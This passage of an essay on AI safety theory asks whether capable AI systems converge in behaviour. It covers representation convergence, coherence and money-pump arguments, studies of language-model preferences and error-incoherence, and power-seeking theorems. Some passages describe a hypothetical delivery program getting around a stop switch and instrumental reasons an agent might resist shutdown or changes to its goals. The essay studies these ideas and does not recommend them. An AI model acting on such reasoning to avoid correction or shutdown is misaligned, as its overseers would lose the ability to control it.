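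All these exponents come from fits, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even the form of the scaling law may be an artifact of fitting too restrictive a formula, and that data preprocessing can change the exponent. The case for a universality class of loss curves is currently reasonable for well-tuned language models of similar design, but weak for other networks.

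### How alike the internal representations are

Networks whose losses follow the same law can still differ internally. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, with similar lists for inputs it treats as alike. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) reports that changing only the optimizer changes the exponents that describe how these representations scale in a transformer.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), it holds that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even when one learns from text and another from images, which suggests that they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Huh and colleagues pictured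 images and texts as different projections of one underlying world, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes.

Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models using 1,024 captioned photographs. For each photograph, they found the k others that an image network represented most similarly, then the k captions that a language model represented as most similar to the photograph's own caption. The score was the average share of the k photographs whose captions were also in the second list. With k = 10, unrelated networks would score about 1% by chance. The score rose as language models became more capable.

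In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that this test detects only coarse similarity. Among 1,024 varied photographs, the nearest neighbors of a picture of a terrier may be the other dogs. Millions of photographs would include many terriers, so the two networks would have to agree on much finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues added more data, the agreement collapsed unless they increased k in proportion, which makes the comparison coarser again. They also found that the rise in agreement levels off for recent language models. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis because the continuing rise was the best reason to expect full convergence.

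Gröger and colleagues found that the similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even if the representations aren't becoming more alike. To correct for this, one can shuffle which items belong together, recompute the score and use the result as a baseline. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the upward trend for measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations, but measures based on neighbors still rose clearly. The networks increasingly placed the same items close together, without matching in how far apart the items were.

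Trained neural networks do converge somewhat. The evidence suggests that different networks place the same inputs near each other, but not that they learn a single shared representation. Overlapping training data could also explain part of this convergence.

### Circuits for the same task

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step of a calculation. Comparing circuits is a stricter test of similarity than comparing representations, because two networks can treat the same inputs as alike but compute their answers differently.

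Clock arithmetic gives a simple example. To add 7 hours to 9 o'clock, a network can represent each hour as a turn of 30 degrees. Nine turns plus seven more end at 120 degrees, the position of 4 o'clock. Another network could use turns of 150 degrees. Sixteen of these turns end at 240 degrees, the same place as four of them, so the answer is again 4. Both networks would get every sum right using the same general method, but with different numbers inside.

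Chughtai and colleagues found this mixture in 2023, when they trained small networks on arithmetic of this kind and on more complicated operations. The networks learned circuits from one mathematical family, but which circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a qualification to other work that found similar computational structures in models of different sizes. If circuits do form universality classes, the classes may have to consist of general methods, with the choice of turn left as a detail that training doesn't erase. The clock example is unusually favorable because a mathematician can list all the possible circuits in advance, which nobody can do for a task like negotiating a contract.

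### What a competent agent has to know

Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what competence requires rather than comparing trained networks. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that competent agents must have learned a model of their environment.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Someone gives the agent a goal made up of as many as n stages, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

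√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof recovers the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, the van program might have to drive the motorway 100 times and commit at the start to one of two goals, finding it clear more than k times or finding it clear at most k times. If the motorway is clear 80% of the time, a competent program will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" as k passes about 80. An observer can work out the probability from where the program switches, even without access to the network's weights.

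For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 with goals of 101 stages and 0.03 with goals of 401. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound at 101 stages is about 0.005, nearly five times the event's actual probability. Two competent agents could therefore agree closely about everyday traffic but have very different expectations about rare events.

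The agent must be competent at goals with several stages, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next moment while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The method's average error was still low, and it fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered goals with more stages. The original proof requires the agent to see everything, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can't.

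This proof is the clearest result so far in which architecture is irrelevant. But the shared feature is knowledge of the environment, and competent agents have to agree about that because the environment has only one set of transition probabilities. Goals have no such correct answer, and the same competent agent can deliver parcels today and collect them tomorrow. In the theorem, someone else supplies the goal, and recovering the model requires knowing it. Richens and colleagues neither assume nor derive consistent preferences for the agent. They claim only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

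### Natural and convergent abstractions

If networks have to know similar things, they might also organize that knowledge into similar concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they will, because the world determines which summaries are useful for prediction. The standard example is a gas. Anyone who wants to predict its effects on something far away needs its temperature and pressure but can ignore the individual molecules, so very different minds should arrive at the concept of temperature.

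*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts but gives a different reason. It argues that learners converge when they have similar data, similar pressures and a limited number of workable solutions, and that convergence can fail if one of these changes. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast through water, although their ancestors looked nothing alike. Squid also live in water but look quite different because they have no backbone.

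Its main evidence concerns image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about almost every photograph of an apple, but changing the pixels in a way that a person barely notices can make it confident that the apple is a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required the same answer for all of them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognize. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the alteration added a dark outline and used the cloud's white pixels as snow.

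This is good evidence that agreement on ordinary inputs can hide a difference. It is weaker evidence about architecture, since Fort and colleagues changed the inputs and the training requirement together. Their method also resembles the renormalization group more than the essay mentions. Reducing an image's resolution averages out small-scale detail, so a classifier that has to give the same answer at every resolution can't rely on that detail.

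Commenters on the essay questioned whether its hypothesis really differs from the older one. One pointed out that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to practically every learner. If those two pressures are enough to produce convergence, the hypothesis can help predict unfamiliar minds, but it loses most of that value if learners must also share more specific pressures. Whether the two are enough has to be asked for each concept, since the answer may well be different for "solid object" and "promise".

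The essay's main concern about AI is the concept of goodness. A language model's idea of a good action might match people's idea in nearly every ordinary case but diverge when a system searches hard for the action that scores highest on it, as the idea of an apple did. The essay leaves open whether this will happen. Another commenter added that having a concept is different from being motivated by it. People understand both selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or altruistic, so even a fully shared concept of goodness would not guarantee shared behavior.

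### Equal performance and different behavior

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, and then behave differently in new situations. Suppose two delivery programs learn from records in which the dispatcher never used the stop switch. When someone does use it, one program might stop and the other might try to get around it, even though their training scores were identical.

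An average loss can also hide differences that do appear in the data. If two language models differ on only one word in a million, and one has a loss 5 points higher on that word, their average losses differ by 0.000005. That difference is far too small to see in a loss curve, even if the word is the model's reply to a request to shut down.

More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, about how strongly the evidence favors one solution over another. Let Δℓ be the extra loss per example of a simple solution compared with a complex one, and let Δλ be how much more complex the second solution is, on the theory's own measure. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the simple solution is approximately

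Δλ × ln n − Δℓ × n

With Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.001, the simple solution is favored until there are about 117,000 examples, even though it is less accurate. If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, Δℓ is zero and the simple one is favored however many examples there are. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution may not be the one the developers intended.

A preference for simplicity could make networks alike, since all of them would tend towards the simplest solution that fits the training data. But the measure of complexity depends on how a network's weights produce its outputs, so a solution that is simple for one architecture may be complex for another. The formula also describes ideal statistical inference, which ordinary training follows only loosely. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether different architectures behave the same way outside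 their training data.

The evidence on knowledge still matters for power-seeking. A program competent at long deliveries may well be able to work out that disabling the stop switch would let it deliver more parcels. Whether it disables the switch depends on how it uses that knowledge and on whether its choices fit any single set of preferences.

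## Whether capable systems become coherent

A program can know its surroundings well and still have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The main argument that capable systems will not stay like this is that inconsistency wastes resources, and whatever makes a system capable, whether training, competition or self-modification, should also tend to remove wasteful behavior. If that is right, inconsistencies shrink in any architecture as optimization continues, much like the details physicists call irrelevant because their effects fade at larger scales.

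### Money pumps

Suppose the van program with circular preferences holds a motorway pass, and a trader offers to swap passes for 1 dollar each time. The program prefers the ferry to the motorway, so it pays 1 dollar for a ferry pass. It then pays another dollar to swap the ferry pass for a back road pass, and a third to swap that for a motorway pass. It now holds the same pass it started with and has lost 3 dollars, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

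Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only on an agent that wants money as well as routes, and an agent that foresaw all three offers might refuse the first. Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter standard in *Money-Pump Arguments*. To show that a preference pattern is irrational, one must describe a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

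People also show a less obvious inconsistency, the Allais paradox. In a simplified version, most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of 5 million to a 10% chance of 1 million. Let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of 1 million and 5 million, and set the utility of winning nothing to zero. The two preferences then require

u₁ > 0.9 × u₅

0.09 × u₅ > 0.1 × u₁

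Multiplying the second line by 10 gives 0.9 × u₅ > u₁, which contradicts the first. So no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

### The argument from optimization pressure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, turned such examples into a prediction about AI in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He first shows how a player with the Allais preferences loses money. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, the player wins 1 million on 90 to 99, and if it is set to B, the player wins 5 million on 91 to 99. The player prefers B and pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. The first die then comes up 9. A now guarantees 1 million and B gives a 90% chance of 5 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

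According to Yudkowsky, such preferences can be removed without anyone recognizing them as irrational, as long as the wasted money counts as a loss. Reinforcement learning, natural selection and an agent's own attempts to improve all favor strategies that lose less, at least when a better strategy takes little computation.

Yudkowsky claims only that optimized agents will *appear* coherent, since perfect coherence would take too much computing. For example, an agent might give a mathematical claim a probability of 0.3. When asked how likely it is that both the claim and a certain lemma are true, it might answer 0.4, because the lemma helps it see how a proof might go. These answers are inconsistent, since two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Yudkowsky grants that someone watching even an advanced agent might catch such a mistake. But he thinks people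 won't be able to predict any large violation in advance, because a powerful agent could find and fix any mistake simple enough for a person to foresee.

Yudkowsky also lists ways the argument could fail. Some inconsistencies may be harmless and so never get corrected. A developer might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. Or the process that makes an agent capable might leave a particular kind of inconsistency in place. Training a network to predict text could well be such a process, because people make the Allais choices, and a model that accurately predicts what people will say has to predict those choices too.

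### Utility functions over whole histories

Shah raises a more basic objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. The theorems behind these arguments are supposed to show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. But the theorems place no limit on what an agent may care about. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to any history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history.

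Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more ordinary example. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted a few days in Paris. Every possible behavior maximizes some utility function over histories, so we can't predict from the coherence theorems alone that a capable AI will gather resources or resist shutdown.

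Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts the logic but thinks it misses how coherence matters. Coherence can make a behavior less likely without ruling it out. Inventing a utility function that fits a behavior also doesn't show that the agent has those preferences. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the argument is over.

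Her example of an AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for agreeing that the user will go only in the evening. The user started with a 5-dollar membership and now pays 6 dollars for a worse one, with morning classes they can't attend. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wanted a good membership and a low price, the assistant, its developer and its user all have a reason to change how it chooses.

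Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it began. An agent that accepts any price between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some intricate sequence of trades. Once it has settled, it wastes less and so pursues its aims more effectively. This seems plausible for agents that already have something like preferences, though Grace admits that the argument may not apply to a system that has none.

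*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another reply to Shah, proposes that behavior is goal-directed if describing it with a utility function is shorter than describing it directly. The twitching robot fails this test, because its utility function has to list every twitch. "Deliver as many parcels as possible on time" might summarize thousands of the van program's choices in one line.

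Training can also narrow down what an agent cares about. If developers score the van program on parcels delivered and money spent, trading in circles lowers its score, so training is likely to remove any preference for such trades. But the worrying kind of coherence would then be a property of systems trained on outcomes, and the training objective would be one of the details that matter in predicting it.

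### Gaps in preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite don't show that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He mainly challenges completeness, the assumption that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

An agent can instead have a gap in its preferences, where it neither prefers one option nor values the two equally. Suppose the van program has no preference between a morning slot at the hospital and one at the school, and still has none if the hospital slot comes with a 1-dollar toll. If the program valued the two slots equally, the toll would make it prefer the school slot.

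Thornley proposes a simple policy to block the money pump that a gap seems to invite. The program never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Without this policy, it could trade the hospital slot for the school slot, then trade the school slot for the hospital slot with the toll, and lose a dollar. Under the policy, it refuses the second trade because it has already turned down the hospital slot without a toll. It never acts against its preferences, and nobody can exploit it in this way.

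Another problem is that the three-dollar pump shows only that preferences shouldn't be circular. Transitivity is a stronger requirement, that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An agent with the first two preferences but no preference between A and C doesn't have circular preferences, but no utility function represents them.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the title is wrong because the theorems are real and describe a kind of coherence. The commenter also asks for a concrete example of a highly capable, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. The request is reasonable, but a lack of examples doesn't show that optimization would make a system's preferences complete.

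Another possible reply is that Thornley's policy gradually fills the gaps in an agent's preferences. Once the program has chosen the school over the hospital, it acts as if the school were better than the hospital with a toll. After many choices, it might look like an agent with complete preferences. But how the gaps fill depends on the order of the offers, so two identical programs could end up acting on different preferences. Agents with gaps could form a stable class of their own, or drift towards different maximizers by accident.

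Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, follows most work in the field in assuming that agents maximize expected utility. He mentions that optimization pressure might justify the assumption but says he is skeptical. He cites Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales, who questions whether an AI would have to act like an expected-utility maximizer to avoid exploitation.

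### How strong the pressure would have to be

The argument works only if an inconsistency causes a loss that training or competition penalizes. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Yair Levy discusses a Mr. S., who has circular preferences among three options but chooses only once, from all three, with no offers to swap. Levy considers him irrational anyway, since whatever he picks, he prefers something else. Levy may be right about rationality, but his judgment doesn't help predict whether AI systems will become coherent, because Mr. S. loses nothing and so nothing pushes him to change.

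The loss also has to be large enough to notice. Suppose a company tests a delivery program on 10,000 trips, which cost about 5 dollars each, with a standard deviation of 2 dollars. Chance makes the average cost vary by about 2 cents from one such trial to the next. If the program loses 3 dollars to a money pump once during the trial, its average cost rises by 0.03 cents. The company could run many such trials without detecting the difference.

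Even if a loss registers, the fix may be narrow. The program might learn to refuse swaps of motorway passes for ferry passes but keep all its other circular preferences. To remove inconsistencies in general, training would have to cover many kinds, or the system would have to recognize what they have in common and be able to change itself. Yudkowsky thinks an advanced agent would recognize the common pattern, as people have. But Grace points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that engineers sometimes achieve quickly what took evolution a very long time, so the comparison doesn't show how fast AI systems will change.

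The pressure to become coherent should therefore be strong on a trading system trained for profit, at least where its mistakes lose money. It is probably much weaker on a chatbot's preferences between outcomes it never has to bring about.

### The preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested those preferences directly in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 18 open and 5 proprietary language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

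They then tried to explain these frequencies with a utility function. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ_x, and its utility varies around that average from one answer to the next with variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, but the formula has only two numbers per outcome, or 1,000 in all. A good fit therefore means that a utility function is a much shorter description of the choices than a list of them.

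The fit improved as models became larger. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1% in the largest models. A model that chose randomly between each pair would produce circles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities also predict answers outside forced choices, although they fail to predict many of them.

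Because the method requires a model to answer "A" or "B", the model can't report a gap in its preferences. Choosing each option half the time could mean that the model values them equally, that it has no ranking of them, or that it always picks whichever option is listed first. To tell a gap from indifference, researchers could make one option slightly better and see whether the model starts to choose it. Greater decisiveness in larger models is therefore weak evidence of complete preferences. The results on circular preferences and on the fit of the utility function are more convincing.

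One finding suggests an inconsistency that the test for circular preferences can't detect. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, discounted the future hyperbolically when choosing between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and this pattern fitted better in larger models. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward n months away by 1 + kn. If k is 0.1, for example, the agent prefers $1,000 today to $1,500 in six months, because the later reward is worth only 1,500 / 1.6, or about $938, to it now. But it prefers $1,500 in 30 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because these are worth $375 and about $294. If it still discounts the same way two years later, it will reverse that choice and take the $1,000. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage each month never reverses its choice this way.

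Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models also had more similar utilities, even across different model families. They think the likely cause is that developers train on overlapping data. If so, one can't conclude from the similarity that architecture makes no difference.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. Consistent failure might come from steady pursuit of a wrong goal, while failures that differ with every attempt are more like accidents.

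Their method splits a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if the mistakes come entirely from scatter. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and took at least 30 samples per question.

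The split is simplest for a computer program that either passes a test or fails it. If a model's programs pass in a fraction p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Here are two invented models:

| Invented model | Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
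| Larger | 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The larger model makes a quarter as many errors as the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is four times as high. The two models' attempts vary by exactly the same amount, so the increase comes entirely from the larger model's lower bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about the model's attitudes, such as those toward its own survival. On the science questions, the OpenAI and Anthropic models could give a probability for each option, which let them express uncertainty instead of having to pick one answer.

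Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions on the software tasks. This could be because models reason longer about hard questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into halves by reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes error-incoherence, since a model may reason longer when an attempt has started badly. When they instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

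In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion weights, error-incoherence on the easiest exam questions fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on both sets of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the exam, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest questions.

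The table suggests that the rise comes partly from models becoming more accurate. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it goes up whenever a model goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding. The link between error-incoherence and long reasoning is harder to explain this way, because models were less accurate on questions that made them reason for longer, and lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce error-incoherence.

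In another experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million weights, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But each network always gave the same output from the same starting point. The variance came from differences between starting points, so it isn't quite the inconsistency between repeated attempts that the other experiments measured.

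The paper also includes a survey from 2023. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behavior fits a single set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings do concern coherence in the sense of one utility function, but they are the impressions of eleven people.

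Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the larger model in the table averaged 16 attempts, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and average over other attempts.

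Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced systems fail at difficult tasks, the failures will look more often like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that their tasks had well-specified objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more reliably, and bias would then make up most of the error.

### Why the two findings need not conflict

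Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one utility function fits a model's choices on average. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error comes from differences between attempts. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose the van program chooses the motorway over the back road in 70% of trials, the back road over the ferry in 70%, and the motorway over the ferry in 85%. Equally spaced average utilities with equal variances reproduce these figures almost exactly, and the majority preferences are not circular. Yet when asked twice to choose between the motorway and the back road, the program gives different answers 42% of the time. The formula in *Utility Engineering* treats this as ordinary noise around a stable ranking.

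The tasks also differed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for single-letter answers, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency in long chains of reasoning and action. A model could consistently rank some outcomes above others and still act inconsistently during a two-hour task.

Neither measure shows directly whether a system has a goal. A navigator who always wants the fastest route will make scattered errors if traffic is hard to predict, and a student who gives the same wrong answer every time may just have learned a false fact. Hägele and colleagues give one example closer to the worry about power-seeking. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposed answers in almost every sample. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical. Still, a single test of that model's attitude to shutdown could have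 been badly misleading.

Whether capable systems form a universality class depends mostly on whether their departures from the ideal agent shrink as they improve, which can happen even while error-incoherence rises. Suppose bias² and variance both start at 0.2, and making a model 100 times larger divides bias² by 10 and variance by 2.5. Total error then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, while error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. In the central limit theorem, skewness likewise comes to dominate the remaining error, yet the sums still approach a normal distribution. The findings of Hägele and colleagues are therefore compatible with convergence, but they give a reason to expect it to be slow on long and difficult tasks, which are the ones most relevant to an AI that might pursue goals of its own.

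The *Utility Engineering* results support the idealized agent as a rough model of the average stated preferences of large language models. They don't show that the models come close to this ideal when acting over long periods, and the models' preferences may look alike because their training data overlaps. In the results on reasoning length, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on the science questions, and it rose at nearly the same rate. But the rates differed between families. On the software tasks, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. All these systems become less consistent as tasks get longer, but they don't yet share anything as exact as a critical exponent.

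## What the power-seeking theorems show to be irrelevant

Capable systems could all become coherent and still have different goals, such as making more deliveries or keeping vans cleaner. Most arguments that they would all seek power anyway start from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Their convergent goals include staying in operation, gathering resources and information, and preventing changes to one's final goals. A program that is switched off can't deliver parcels or clean vans. A program whose goal is to deliver parcels would also expect fewer deliveries if an engineer changed its goal to cleaning vans, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Tarsney remarks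 that many if not all of these goals are forms of power, because they make an agent better able to bring about whatever it wants.

Bostrom's statement combines two claims, which the philosopher David Thorstad separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Hardly anyone doubts that survival or money would help with a wide range of goals. The second claim is harder to establish, because an agent may have other values that stop it from pursuing them.

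### Shutdown or a junction

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of power-seeking. They looked for a source of power-seeking that involves no instincts, because skeptics such as Yann LeCun had suggested that the worry about it came from reading human instincts into machines. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent moves between them by taking actions. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible.

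Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently, and the other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to any of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there forever. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so let the rewards of the four end states (shutdown, A, B and C) be drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, only the end state matters. Whatever the shape of the distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, and three lie beyond the junction, so the agent goes to the junction with probability 3/4. With 1,000 end states beyond the junction, the probability would be 1,000/1,001.

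The agent's patience does make a difference. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, and that the junction itself has a reward J. Let R be the reward for shutdown and M the best of the other three. The agent goes to the junction if

(1 − γ) × J + γ × M > R

If all the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, J averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4. The probability that R falls below the left side is the average of the left side, 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) goes to the junction half the time. This rises to 72.5% when γ = 0.9 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

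Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent can expect to collect from there on, averaged over possible goals. They leave out the reward of the state itself, since the agent is already there, and scale the result so it stays finite for very patient agents. With uniform rewards, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4. An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more power. Under this definition, an agent can gain power without taking any from people, because the definition involves no other agents.

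### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Nobody chooses the goals of real systems by drawing independent random numbers, so Turner and colleagues replaced the random draw with a counting argument that works for any reward function.

Let shutdown be worth 10, A 6, B 3 and C 0. An agent with this goal shuts down. If someone swaps the rewards of shutdown and A, the agent goes through the junction to A. Swapping shutdown with B or C also sends it to the junction. So every arrangement of the four numbers that favors shutdown has three counterparts that favor the junction, and no two arrangements share a counterpart. Of the 24 possible arrangements, six favor shutdown and 18 favor the junction.

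The general theorem uses the same idea. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. When it does, and the environment meets some conditions, at least as many arrangements of any reward function favor the larger set as favor the smaller. In a later version, if the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller, at least n times as many arrangements favor the larger set.

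For agents that discount the future, the options have to match so exactly that few realistic environments qualify. The theorem applies more widely to agents that maximize average reward, because only the states where they can end up have to match. Such an agent tends not to settle in any one state if it could reach and stay in several others. A robot, for example, will probably not idle forever at the exact center of a room, although it may well pass through that spot. No agent can pass through permanent shutdown, so most goals favor avoiding it altogether. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads immediately to one final screen, while surviving leaves thousands of endings open. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, even though few resemble the game's real score.

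This result implies that the goal usually doesn't matter, but "usually" here counts every arrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards. Their theorem also covers only perfect optimization in a finite world that the agent can observe completely.

### Procedures that can be retargeted

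*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the requirement of perfect optimization. The counting argument works whether or not the agent chooses the best end state, as long as swapping the rewards would swap the decision. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure with this property retargetable, meaning that changing its goal readily changes which outcomes it brings about.

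For a precise definition, let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its goal is θ. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every goal θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ)

Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes has the tendency if set B contains a copy of set A. This includes satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. In the four-state example, six procedures give these results over the 24 arrangements of 10, 6, 3 and 0:

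| Procedure | Average chance of going to the junction |
|---|---|
| Picks the best end state | 75% |
| Picks the worst end state | 75% |
| Picks at random among end states worth at least 5 | 75% |
| Picks any end state at random | 75% |
| Tosses a coin between the two first actions | 50% |
| Always shuts down | 0% |

An agent that aims for the worst outcome avoids shutdown as often as one that aims for the best. The first four procedures agree because none of them favors an end state for any reason except its reward, so the average over all the arrangements depends only on the number of end states on each side. In this sense the decision procedure is irrelevant and retargetability is what matters. The coin toss gives a different result because it selects a first move instead of an end state. The last procedure isn't retargetable, since changing the goal never affects what it does.

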